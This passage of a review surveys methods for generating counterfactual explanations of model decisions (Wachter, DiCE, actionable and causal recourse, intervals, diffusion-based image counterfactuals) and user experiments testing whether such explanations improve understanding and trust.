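Wachter and colleagues show how much this matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. For each student, they looked for changes that would produce an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, unscaled squared distance gave a counterfactual with an LSAT score of 20.6 and an impossible grade average of 8.4. This distance counts one point of grade average as the same size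 of change as one point on the exam, although exam scores vary far more. Using the MAD-scaled distance left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the LSAT score to 34.9.

The network's input for race was 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the first searches sometimes returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. The team fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer result. The final counterfactuals for the Black students raised their exam scores and changed their race to white. Those for the white students didn't mention race, although the same network made the predictions for both groups.

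### Few changes, realistic cases and several options

Later researchers added further requirements, many of which a computer can score. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, give the usual definitions, though they found only weak agreement between such scores and people's ratings:

- sparsity = the number of features for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ
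- proximity = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|
- closeness to the data = the average distance from x′ to its nearest neighbours in the training data (they use five)

Lower is better for all three. Proximity spares the applicant effort. It also matters because a case further away than necessary can contain changes that don't affect the decision, as Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the lender tells a woman that a man with a balance of 8 would have got the loan. This is true, but it suggests her gender counted against her even if the model ignores gender.

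Closeness to the data measures plausibility, or how much the changed case resembles somebody who could exist. It can conflict with sparsity. Raising only the applicant's income to 62.5 is a sparse change, but if nearly everybody who earns that much has more than 4 in the bank, raising the bank balance too would produce a more typical case.

An applicant may also find one suggestion impossible and another easy, which is a reason to offer several. Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE ("diverse counterfactual explanations"), searches for *k* counterfactuals c₁ … cₖ at once by minimising

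(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in the Wachter objective. The last term rewards diversity. K is a table whose entry for any two counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + the distance between them), and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals at distance *d* from each other, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are 1 apart, and 0.94 if they are 3 apart, so moving them apart increases the determinant, but by less and less as the distance grows.

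DiCE also changes the first term. If the desired output is a probability of 1, a squared gap keeps pushing the case further into the approved region after the decision has changed. DiCE instead uses a "hinge" loss, which drops to zero once the model's raw score passes the threshold by a fixed margin. After the search, the software tries to undo the smaller changes one at a time, and stops before the decision switches back.

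Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on neural networks using four public datasets about income, credit and bail. Nearly all of the counterfactuals it returned were distinct and changed the decision, even when the researchers asked for ten. Versions without the diversity term produced more duplicates and failures as the number requested rose. However, the more diverse counterfactuals lay further from the original case. DiCE is still a standard baseline, for example in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

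One of the classifiers predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. DiCE produced four counterfactuals for a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job. In one, she was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. In another, she had finished professional school, worked 57 hours a week and was married. Mothilal and colleagues attributed the marriages to the correlation in the data between being married and earning more. All four counterfactuals correctly describe the classifier, but as advice they range from demanding to absurd. DiCE lets users fix some features or limit their range, so someone has to decide what a person can change.

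### What the applicant can change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build that decision into the search:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

Here *a* is an action, meaning a list of changes to the features, and A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. A(x) excludes impossible changes, such as getting younger, losing a doctorate or holding half a credit card. The method works for weighted sums like the lender's formula. It treats the problem as an integer program, a kind of optimisation over separate options that existing software solves well. In the paper's tests, the software took less than a tenth of a second to return either the easiest action or a proof that no permitted action would work.

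The proof matters because a Wachter-style search can fail even when a counterfactual exists. Ustun and colleagues used their method to audit classifiers on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, and found that some versions left some customers with no way to get approved. They traced this to a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted. They suggest recording whether the person has defaulted *recently* instead, so that an old default eventually stops counting.

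To measure cost they use percentiles, which avoids comparing different units:

cost = max over features j of |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

Qⱼ is the share of the population at or below a given value of feature j. A cost of 0.25 means the person must move past a quarter of the population on at least one feature. To produce advice, they prefer a version in which moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile has a higher cost than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

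Some permitted changes aren't sensible. In another of their experiments, one of the changes listed for a 28-year-old was to go from having no payments 60 to 89 days late to having one. Late payments were on the list of things a person can change, but nobody had set a rule that they should change in only one direction.

These methods also assume that every feature moves on its own. Karimi and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, at a bank that lends if salary + 5 × balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in this population save 30% of their salary. The consequences of a raise then follow in three steps:

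1. Work out what the rule leaves unexplained about this person: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Make the change, here a salary of 85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it: the balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, compared with $25,000 under the ordinary counterfactual. If the same savings rule applied to our lender's applicant, they would need 6.5 more income instead of 12.5. Side effects can also make things worse. If a farm moves its rice paddy uphill to match the higher altitude in a counterfactual, the paddy will also be colder, and the harvest may not improve.

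Karimi and colleagues therefore first work out each action's consequences, then search for the action that takes the least effort. Their formula has the same form as Ustun and colleagues' but replaces x + a with the case after all dependent features have adjusted. It also allows for features like a credit score, which people can't change directly but which changes when they change something else. For a 32-year-old man whom a German credit model judged a bad risk, the ordinary method recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Across 50 such people, the ordinary recommendations took on average 39% more effort than the causal ones under one type of model and 65% more under another.

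Those percentages depend on the team's own cost function and on causal rules estimated from the data by linear regression. The team proves that, if the causal rules are right, the causal method never recommends a costlier action than the ordinary one. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causes out, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain. They also wanted counterfactuals to be useful for checking the file for mistakes. If a bank has recorded the wrong balance, correcting it doesn't alter the applicant's income, so it makes sense to treat the features as independent.

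### Ranges in place of single cases

All of these methods return point counterfactuals, each of which is a single changed case. If the spreads are again 20 and 2, the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual for the two-unit network is a balance of 5, which lies exactly on the decision boundary. If the applicant saves the extra thousand but their income falls from 50 to 49, the score is −0.06 and the lender refuses again.

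An interval counterfactual gives a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and every case within these limits gets the favourable decision. Günther and colleagues write this condition as f(x) ≥ t for all x with l < x < u, where t is the threshold, l and u are the lists of limits, and a limit may be infinite. For the two-unit network, one interval counterfactual is "any income above 45 with any balance above 6". It requires at least a thousand dollars more in savings than the point counterfactual, but it allows for a pay cut. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, credit a 2024 paper by Maragno and colleagues with proposing to generate whole regions this way, and note that almost all existing methods still return single points.

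Intervals are harder to produce because the software has to establish that the model refuses no case inside the limits, rather than run it on just one case. This is easy for the two-unit network, since within those limits more income or more savings never lowers the score. A larger network may have small pockets of refusals inside a region where it otherwise approves everyone, and testing a sample of cases can miss them.

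### Why the nearest image can look like noise

The same search on an image classifier often returns a picture that looks identical to the original, or one with a few stray dots. Freiesleben shows a handwritten zero that a network classifies as a five when there are random dots around it. Computer security researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and they had been producing them with the same optimisation for years before anyone proposed using it to explain decisions.

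A change too small to see can be enough to alter an image classifier's decision. For example, a classifier might give each pixel in a 10,000-pixel image a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is as much as the refused applicant was missing. No viewer would notice a 1% change in brightness. A lender that uses two features cannot spread a large effect over thousands of tiny changes in this way.

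Freiesleben offers a more general reason. Realistic images are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and the training images for different labels are far apart. The closest image with another label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and networks are unreliable on such images. Tables of facts about people have fewer features than images, with simpler relationships between them, and researchers usually add constraints that keep the changed case realistic.

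Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name", though they noted that the distance measures usually used to find adversarial examples spread small changes over many variables. *Semantics and explanation* argues that the two are formally equivalent, but that a counterfactual explains only if its inputs mean something to people, such as income rather than the brightness of one pixel. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their answers can differ.

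Freiesleben objects that an input is an adversarial example only if the model mislabels it, which isn't required of a counterfactual. A perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because some small change to an image of a 3 really would turn it into a 9. Likewise, if a bank's model uses the number of pets an applicant has, an applicant who invents two more pets to get approved has produced an adversarial example, because their ability to repay hasn't changed. This seems the more useful distinction, but it requires somebody to know the right answer for the changed case, and for loans often nobody does.

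### Keeping changes to images meaningful

For images, researchers now usually look for the smallest change that is also "semantically meaningful", in the words of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023). To find one, they combine the classifier with a generative model, which has learned from many images what realistic ones look like. Early methods used variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, while most recent ones use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. The method DiME uses the classifier's gradients to steer this process towards the desired label. The classifier was trained on clean images, so at each step DiME must produce a clean version of the half-finished image for it to classify, which is slow.

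Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, avoid much of this work by staying at one level of noise:

1. Mix the original image with a fixed proportion of random noise.
2. Use the classifier's gradients to find the region that matters most for the desired label, and allow changes only there and in regions found in earlier rounds.
3. Adjust the noisy image so that the desired label becomes more probable, with a penalty for departing from the original.
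4. Let the generative model predict a clean image from the noisy one, and blend the relevant region into the original.
5. Run the classifier on the result. Stop if the probability of the desired label has reached a set level, and otherwise return to step 2.

Step 4 makes the change visible to people. The generative model has learned to produce realistic images, so it tends to turn a pattern of specks into something like a raised corner of the mouth. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces, where it changed whether the person seemed to be smiling or how old they looked, and on chest X-rays, where it removed pacemakers that a classifier might use as a shortcut. The method made 1,000 counterfactuals for the smiling task in about six minutes. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), which also confines changes to the relevant region, took about three times as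 long, though it was more than 30 times as fast as its own baseline.

However, the generative model may contribute a lot to a realistic picture, and the viewer can't tell how much. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses a second classifier that resists adversarial changes to keep the changes to the picture meaningful, so the result partly reflects a model that didn't make the decision. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second classifier by using only part of the original classifier's gradients. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a classifier into the generative model and lets users switch named concepts on and off.

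The noise may also show accurately what the classifier responds to. In a 2019 paper that Freiesleben cites, Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't use. Other researchers explain adversarial examples differently, and the question remains open. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a method that replaces the noise with a smile can show the viewer a cause that is clearer but less important, so an auditor looking for shortcuts would want to see both versions.

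## Do counterfactual explanations help people understand a decision?

Only an experiment with people can show whether counterfactuals help them understand a decision, though a computer can check that a counterfactual is true of the model. Researchers seldom run such experiments. By 2022 they had published more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, but *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers in which only 21% included any test with users, and about 7% tested a specific property of the method they proposed. Röber and colleagues put the share of method papers with any user evaluation at 7%, while *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) puts the share of counterfactual papers with one at a third. The counts probably differ in what they include, but by any of them, most papers offered no evidence that people understand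 what the method produces.

### What the experiments measure

The usual test of understanding has two phases. Participants first study a set of cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation of it. They then predict the model's decisions on new cases, without explanations. The measure of their understanding is the share they predict correctly, rather than their own rating of how well they understand.

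In principle, counterfactuals should prepare people well for this test. Under the lender's formula, the applicant with an income of 50 learns that a balance of 8 would have been enough. An applicant with an income of 40 would learn that they needed a balance of 11.2. Those are two points on the decision boundary, and a reader who knew that the boundary was a straight line could use them to draw the rest of it and predict every other decision. A causal explanation, such as "refused because the balance was low", names a feature but gives no amount, so it doesn't locate the boundary. Few people will work out the line, and the experiments test how much of this information they pick up without doing so.

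A test score means little without a comparison group, because people learn from examples even when nobody explains them, and they often know something about the subject beforehand. A group that sees the same cases without explanations shows how well people would have done anyway. Some researchers instead give the comparison group a plain description of the outcome ("John is over the limit"), so that everyone has a sentence to read. But doing better than either kind of group doesn't show that the counterfactual form matters, since any sentence that points to an important feature might help just as much. To test whether the form matters, researchers need a group that gets causal explanations.

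### Counterfactuals against causal explanations

Warren and colleagues compared counterfactuals with causal explanations and plain descriptions. Their 127 participants used an app called SafeLimit, which judges whether somebody is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses five features: units of alcohol, body weight, how long the person has been drinking, gender, and whether their stomach is full or empty. In the first phase, participants judged 40 people, and after each judgment they saw the correct answer and a sentence that depended on their group. The counterfactual group read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the description group read only that he was over the limit. In the second phase, everyone judged 40 new people without feedback.

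Across the two phases, the counterfactual group got 63.6% right, the causal group 61.4% and the description group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and description groups was statistically significant, and it amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. The counterfactual group was more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group was, but not significantly more accurate.

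The type of feature affected accuracy more than the type of explanation did. In each question of the second phase, participants had to consider a specified feature. They were more accurate when it was categorical with two possible values (gender or a full stomach) than when it was continuous (weight or drinking time). Between the first phase and the second, accuracy rose for the two categorical features but not for any of the continuous ones. This happened in all three groups, so it isn't evidence that counterfactuals work better when they mention categorical features. People may just learn a rule about a yes-or-no feature more easily than they learn a threshold. Warren and colleagues also point out that the number of distinct values may matter more than the type of feature. In their materials, drinking time had 60 different values and weight had 36. Either explanation would be a problem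 for lending, where the important features are mostly amounts of money.

In four experiments published in 2023, psychologists at Trinity College Dublin looked further into the gap between ratings and accuracy. They used the drink-driving app and an invented chemical-safety app with the same cases and logic but unfamiliar names. Units of alcohol, for example, became the chemical's pH. Each participant used one app and saw either counterfactual or causal explanations.

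In the first experiment, 177 people rated how helpful they found explanations of 16 decisions, then predicted the decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but their predictions were no more accurate after reading them. Average accuracy was 66% for the familiar app and 56%, or about nine right answers out of 16, for the unfamiliar chemical app. Guessing would give 50%. The test was hard because the researchers deliberately chose cases close to the legal limit.

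None of the four experiments had a group without explanations, so they can't show whether either kind helped. The researchers relied on Warren and colleagues' earlier comparison for that. The two kinds of explanation were also more alike than in the earlier experiment. The counterfactual was that Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol", and the causal explanation was that she was under it "because she drank few units". Neither gives an amount, so neither shows where the limit is. The result is good evidence that the wording alone makes little difference to prediction, but weaker evidence about the counterfactuals that real methods produce, which normally contain amounts.

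In the second experiment, 173 people made decisions for themselves. After studying the explained cases, they imagined that the details of each new case were their own and said whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the app's. The researchers excluded another 49 people who had strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink. Average accuracy was 63% for the familiar app and 57% for the unfamiliar one. This time the counterfactual group did slightly better overall.

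But the advantage depended on the app's decision. When the app classified going ahead as safe, the counterfactual group was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the causal group. When the app classified it as unsafe, the counterfactual group was about 8 points less accurate. With eight cases of each kind, the net gain was about 3.5 points, or roughly half a case in 16.

The researchers suggest that an explanation works best when it includes the bad outcome. A counterfactual includes it when the person is safe, because it describes what would have put them over the limit, and a causal explanation includes it when the person is unsafe. A simpler possibility is that counterfactuals merely made people more willing to go ahead. Since going ahead was correct in every safe case and wrong in every unsafe one, the counterfactual group would then do better on the safe cases and worse on the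 unsafe ones, which is what happened. The group could still score higher overall, because participants in general erred towards caution and did much better on the unsafe cases. The second experiment therefore doesn't establish that counterfactuals helped people understand the app better.

In the last two experiments, the researchers made the apps always wrong by reversing every decision. They changed the explanations to match, so that drinking less, for instance, would supposedly have put somebody over the limit. They asked 184 people to predict the app's decisions and 186 to make their own. Counterfactual and causal explanations did equally well on helpfulness and accuracy.

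Participants agreed with the familiar app's reversed decisions in only 42% of cases when they were predicting the app and 43% when they were deciding for themselves, compared with 52% and 53% for the chemical app. Those deciding for themselves had good reason to ignore an app that was wrong about drinking. But those predicting were supposed to say what the app would do, and they had just seen it make 16 reversed decisions, each with an explanation. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong, since they rated the explanations as much less helpful than the chemical group did. Even so, they mostly predicted that the app would follow the ordinary facts about alcohol, and they were more confident than the chemical group. Much of the 66% in the first experiment therefore probably came from what participants already knew about drinking.

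### Ranges in place of single cases

People may not learn enough from a single changed case. Röber and colleagues tested whether interval counterfactuals, which give ranges of values, work better. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each house had ten features, such as floor area, garden size and year of construction. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw SHAP values, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the model's valuation by 50,000.

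In the first task, participants saw 20 houses with the model's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price. The interval group made smaller errors than the group without explanations, but the SHAP and point groups did not do significantly better than that group. In the second task, participants estimated both the true price and the model's prediction for 20 more houses before seeing the prediction or the explanation. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate, including the estimate of the model's prediction, which is the usual test of understanding.

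The explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, so the analysis by Röber and colleagues doesn't support their claim that the results "clearly show the superiority" of intervals over the other types. On their standardised scale, intervals reduced the error by 0.164 and point counterfactuals by 0.123. The reduction for intervals passes the conventional threshold for significance and the one for point counterfactuals narrowly misses it (p = 0.079), but the difference between the two is so small that it could easily be chance.

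The first task is also a doubtful measure of understanding, because the model's prediction was on the screen. Participants who stayed close to that prediction could have improved their estimates without learning anything about how the model reached it. In a later task, the interval group let the model decide more often than the group without explanations. This is consistent with intervals making people follow the model more, but doesn't prove it.

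### Games in which counterfactuals help

The clearest successes come from Kuhl and colleagues' computer game, Alien Zoo. Players feed a pack of 20 aliens for twelve rounds, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple checks on their features, predicts from the chosen diet how much the pack will grow or shrink. After every second round, players review their last two diets. In the 2022 experiments, one group also saw a similar but more successful alternative to each of those diets. The control group saw only its own choices and their results.

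The first experiment, with 39 people in the analysis, used a rule that depended on three plants. By the last round, nobody in the control group had raised their pack above the minimum size of two, while packs in the counterfactual group had grown. The counterfactual group was also better at naming the plants that mattered, averaging 3.0 correct answers out of five compared with 1.9 for the control group. The second experiment had 43 people and a simpler rule based on two plants. Some control players now improved, though the counterfactual group still did much better in the game. Overall, the two groups were about equally good at sorting relevant plants from irrelevant ones, but everyone in the counterfactual group identified the plant that drove growth, compared with 57% of the control group.

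These effects are much larger than any in the prediction experiments, but the task is different. Players are trying to find a better diet, and the counterfactual gives them one. A player who copies it will do better in the next round whether or not they have worked out the rule. The counterfactual group also saw extra examples of diets and their effects that the control group did not see.

A later experiment helps separate these two explanations. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) divided 161 people into four groups. After every second round, one group saw two diets that would have worked better, another saw two that would have worked worse, a third saw one of each, and the control group saw none. The "better" group outperformed all the others. The mixed group also outperformed the control group, but the "worse" group did not.

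The "worse" diets described the model just as accurately as the "better" ones, and there were just as many of them, so players could have used either to learn the rule. The extra examples therefore can't account for the whole advantage, and players seem to have benefited mainly from being pointed in the direction they wanted to go. Kuhl and colleagues offer a related account based on motivation, in which an explanation works better when it matches what the person is trying to achieve.

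The questionnaire after the game fits this interpretation. When the players sorted the plants into relevant and irrelevant, none of the counterfactual groups beat the control group. The control group averaged 6.7 out of ten, the "better" group 6.6 and the "worse" group 5.2. The control group's average is probably too high, because the analysis left out "I do not know" answers, which were relatively common in that group. Even so, the questionnaire gives no sign that the large advantage in the game came from better explicit knowledge of the rule.

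In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) adapted the game to compare two methods of generating counterfactuals, DiCE and their own UFCE ("user feedback-based counterfactual explanation"). DiCE returns several diverse options. UFCE takes the ranges that a user is willing to accept and looks nearby for a case that changes one, two or three features. In this version of the game, players had a limited budget for leaves and three planets to complete, and the model was a logistic regression. The analysis included 70 of the 101 participants.

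Both counterfactual groups identified the relevant plants better than a control group and scored higher in the game. The UFCE group outscored the DiCE group but was no better at identifying the plants. DiCE players more often changed the two plants that had no effect, which wasted their budget.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to understanding. When players in the counterfactual groups failed to find a healthy diet, a help button offered suggestions, but the control group had no such button. According to the paper, the software also fed its computed counterfactual to the alien after the player reviewed it. The score may therefore reflect the quality of the suggested diets as much as what players learned. The question about relevant plants is better evidence of learning, and the two methods did equally well on it.

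### More counterfactuals and more control

People might learn more by exploring many counterfactuals. In a 2023 experiment by Bove and colleagues involving a loan application, participants understood more when they saw several counterfactuals instead of one. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, by Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, cites that result and tests whether it also helps to let people steer the search for counterfactuals.

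Sixty-four students of technical subjects spent half an hour with a random forest whose inputs were labelled only A to E. They could choose among ten cases and ask for ten counterfactuals at a time, as often as they liked. One group used fixed settings. For a second group, the computer randomly varied which features the counterfactuals were likely to change. The third group controlled this with sliders and could also exclude features. Participants then said which features affected the outcome, predicted decisions on new cases, and chose the changes most likely to reverse a decision.

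The groups averaged 7.7, 7.7 and 7.4 out of ten, with no significant difference between them. The slider group explored about twice as much as the fixed group, and reported more frustration and mental effort. The fixed group rated its own understanding at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.1 for the slider group.

These scores look much better than those for the drink-driving app, but all three groups saw counterfactuals, so nobody knows what students would have scored without them. The participants had also completed a tutorial on counterfactuals and passed a short quiz, which few loan applicants will have done. The experiment does show that giving people more control over the search didn't help them learn more, at least for a model with five inputs.

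In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people can tell what an explanation states from what it leaves out. Each of their 200 participants judged statements about explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree. People found it harder to recognise the information in a counterfactual than in a list of feature importances, but they were also less likely to read something into the counterfactual that wasn't there. One such mistake would be to assume that the feature a counterfactual changes must be the most important one.

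In Silva, Schrum and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about short texts, with suggestions from a virtual assistant. The assistant gave one of seven kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, or none. People who found the assistant more explainable tended to score higher, but this correlation may arise because people who found the questions easy also found the assistant clear. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the experiment tests whether explanations help people answer questions, not whether they help people understand a model.

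### The results side by side

| Experiment | People and model | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 127; formula | Causal explanation; plain description | Predicting the app's decisions | Counterfactuals beat descriptions by 4.6 points; no significant difference from causal |
| Trinity College Dublin, first | 177; formula | Causal explanation only | Predicting the app's decisions | No difference, though people rated counterfactuals as more helpful |
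| Trinity, second | 173; formula | Causal explanation only | Own decisions that agree with the app | Counterfactuals slightly better overall, worse for unsafe cases |
| Trinity, third and fourth | 184 and 186; reversed formula | Causal explanation only | Predictions; own decisions | No difference |
| Röber and colleagues | 236; random forest | No explanation; SHAP; point against interval | Estimating prices; predicting the model | Only intervals beat no explanation on prices; nothing helped prediction |
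| Kuhl and colleagues, 2022 | 39 and 43; decision trees | Own past choices only | Game score; naming relevant plants | Better game scores in both; better at naming plants only with the harder rule |
| Kuhl and colleagues, 2023 | 161; decision tree | Own past choices; "better" against "worse" | Game score; naming relevant plants | "Better" and mixed groups beat the control in the game; none did at naming plants |
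| Suffian and colleagues | 70; logistic regression | No explanation; UFCE against DiCE | Game score; naming relevant plants | Both beat the control; UFCE beat DiCE only in the game |
| Kölmel and colleagues | 64; random forest | Fixed, random or user-controlled search | Ten-point test of understanding | No difference |
| Xuan and colleagues | 200; logistic regression and decision tree | Three other kinds of explanation | Judging what an explanation states | Harder to understand than feature importance, but less often over-read |
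| Silva and colleagues | 286; no model | Six other kinds of explanation; none | Answering questions with help | Scores rose with rated explainability (a correlation) |

### Why the results differ

Whether counterfactuals helped depended largely on the task. They helped most when people were trying to change an outcome and the explanation gave them a change that worked. They helped little or not at all when people had to predict the model's decision in someone else's case. Other experiments had similar results. Suffian and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Dai and colleagues in which counterfactuals did no better than plain descriptions on prediction and diagnosis tasks, in both a farming setting and an abstract one. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated diabetes app, explanations that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative helped people identify the decisive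 feature but not predict the advice.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that their game succeeded because players learn by doing, whereas participants in some earlier experiments read one explanation after another and then took a test. This may be part of the reason, but Warren and colleagues' participants also made a judgement and got feedback 40 times before the final test, and counterfactuals still improved their scores by less than two correct answers in 40.

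Mental effort may be another reason people don't use all the information in a counterfactual. To understand "if John had drunk 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under the limit", a reader has to keep both the real John and the imagined one in mind, while a causal sentence requires only the real one. Experiments that track where people look while they listen to such sentences provide good evidence for this. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which people were slower and less accurate when asked whether a change to the input would alter a recommendation than when asked to predict the recommendation. A counterfactual thus gives people more to learn from but takes more effort to understand, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

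Familiarity with the subject had a larger and more consistent effect than the kind of explanation. In the first Trinity experiment, familiarity accounted for about 14% of the variation in accuracy, and the kind of explanation accounted for almost none. Prior knowledge raises scores when the model behaves as people expect, which can look like understanding of the model, but it misleads them when the model behaves oddly. This is a serious limitation, because people most need explanations when a model has learned something odd, such as the rule that asthma protects against pneumonia. The reversed apps were an extreme case, and a model that is wrong only occasionally might be easier or harder to understand.

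People's ratings of explanations did not reliably match how much the explanations helped them. In two experiments, people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations, even though the counterfactuals did not make them significantly more accurate. In Kuhl and colleagues' 2023 experiment, players who saw better diets did far better than the control group but rated the feedback no more highly. A developer who only asks users whether an explanation was helpful could therefore pick the wrong one.

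None of these 13 experiments used a neural network, and most used models simple enough for a person to write down. Five used a formula for blood alcohol or a disguised or reversed version of it. Three used a single decision tree, one used a logistic regression, and one used both a tree and a logistic regression. Two used random forests, which are hard to read but much smaller than most modern networks, and one used no model.

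This could bias the results either way. In the blood-alcohol formula, another drink always raises the level, so a counterfactual about one person is a reasonable guide to the next. In the two-unit network, an extra thousand dollars of income helped one applicant and hurt another, so a reader who generalised from the first would be wrong about the second. But when a model is simple, people can learn a lot from examples alone, which leaves less for an explanation to add. In Kuhl and colleagues' study, control players learned something when the rule involved two plants but nothing when it involved three, and counterfactuals improved people's knowledge of which plants mattered with the three-plant rule.

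## Do satisfaction, trust and automatic scores show that an explanation works?

Testing understanding takes time and patient participants. It is quicker to ask people whether they like an explanation, check whether they trust the model more after reading it, or have a computer score the explanation. These measures are useful only if they rise and fall with understanding, and helpfulness ratings did not in the first Trinity experiment.

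### What customers prefer

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) uses choice-based conjoint analysis, a method from marketing. People repeatedly choose between two products that differ in several ways, and a statistical model estimates how much each characteristic influenced their choices. Here the products were explanations of why a fictional customer had seen an advert or received a loan decision.

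Each question compared a counterfactual with a ranking of the most influential features. A one-sided ranking lists only the features that pushed towards the decision, and a two-sided ranking also includes those that pushed against it. The explanations also differed in length (three features or six) and in detail (a named website or just "sports websites").

The analysis gives each format a number called a part-worth, and the part-worths of the three formats add up to zero. In the usual model for such data, the chance that an average respondent picks explanation A over an otherwise identical explanation B is

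1 / (1 + e^−(part-worth of A − part-worth of B))

| Decision explained | Counterfactual | One-sided ranking | Two-sided ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert shown | −0.44 | 0.77 | −0.33 |
| Loan refused (first study) | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Laptop loan approved | −0.92 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Mortgage approved | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Laptop loan refused | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The first two rows come from a study of 216 people. For adverts, the one-sided ranking was 1.2 ahead of the counterfactual, which means that an average respondent would choose the ranking about 77% of the time. For refused loans, the differences between formats were not significant. A second study, with 960 people, compared refusals with approvals. After a mortgage approval, an average respondent would choose the two-sided ranking over the counterfactual about 83% of the time. After a refusal, whether of a laptop loan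 or a mortgage, counterfactuals were about as popular as rankings, and no format was significantly ahead.

Ramon and colleagues had predicted this pattern from research showing that people find it easier to think about why something happened than about when it would not have happened. A counterfactual for an advert describes the websites a customer would have had to avoid to not see it, while a counterfactual for a refused loan describes how to get the loan, which is more appealing. But the formats also differed in other ways, such as their use of double negatives and numerical weights, and any of these differences could have affected the choices.

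People also preferred explanations with six features to those with three in every setting except refused laptop loans, where the difference was not significant. These people therefore did not want the sparse explanations that most counterfactual methods aim for. Neither study tested understanding, so it is unknown whether respondents would have learned more from the longer explanations. They were also choosing for a fictional customer rather than trying to understand a refusal of their own.

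### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose a model gives the right advice in 80 out of 100 cases. A loan officer follows 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, and otherwise does the opposite. The officer decides 62 cases correctly, 56 by following right advice and 6 by rejecting wrong advice.

If an explanation makes the officer more trusting, so that they follow 90% of the advice, they get 72 + 2 = 74 cases right. This is an improvement, but the officer now catches only two of the model's 20 errors instead of six, and would get more cases right by always following the model. To beat the model, the officer has to follow right advice more often than wrong advice. For example, following 90% of the right advice and half of the wrong advice would give 72 + 10 = 82.

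The extra trust does harm wherever the model is usually wrong. If it is right for only 40 out of 100 applicants in some group, the same rise from 70% to 90% lowers the officer's number of correct decisions from 46 to 42. An experiment therefore has to include wrong outputs and report separately how often people followed them. Röber and colleagues found that people with interval counterfactuals let the model decide more often, which is neither good nor bad by itself.

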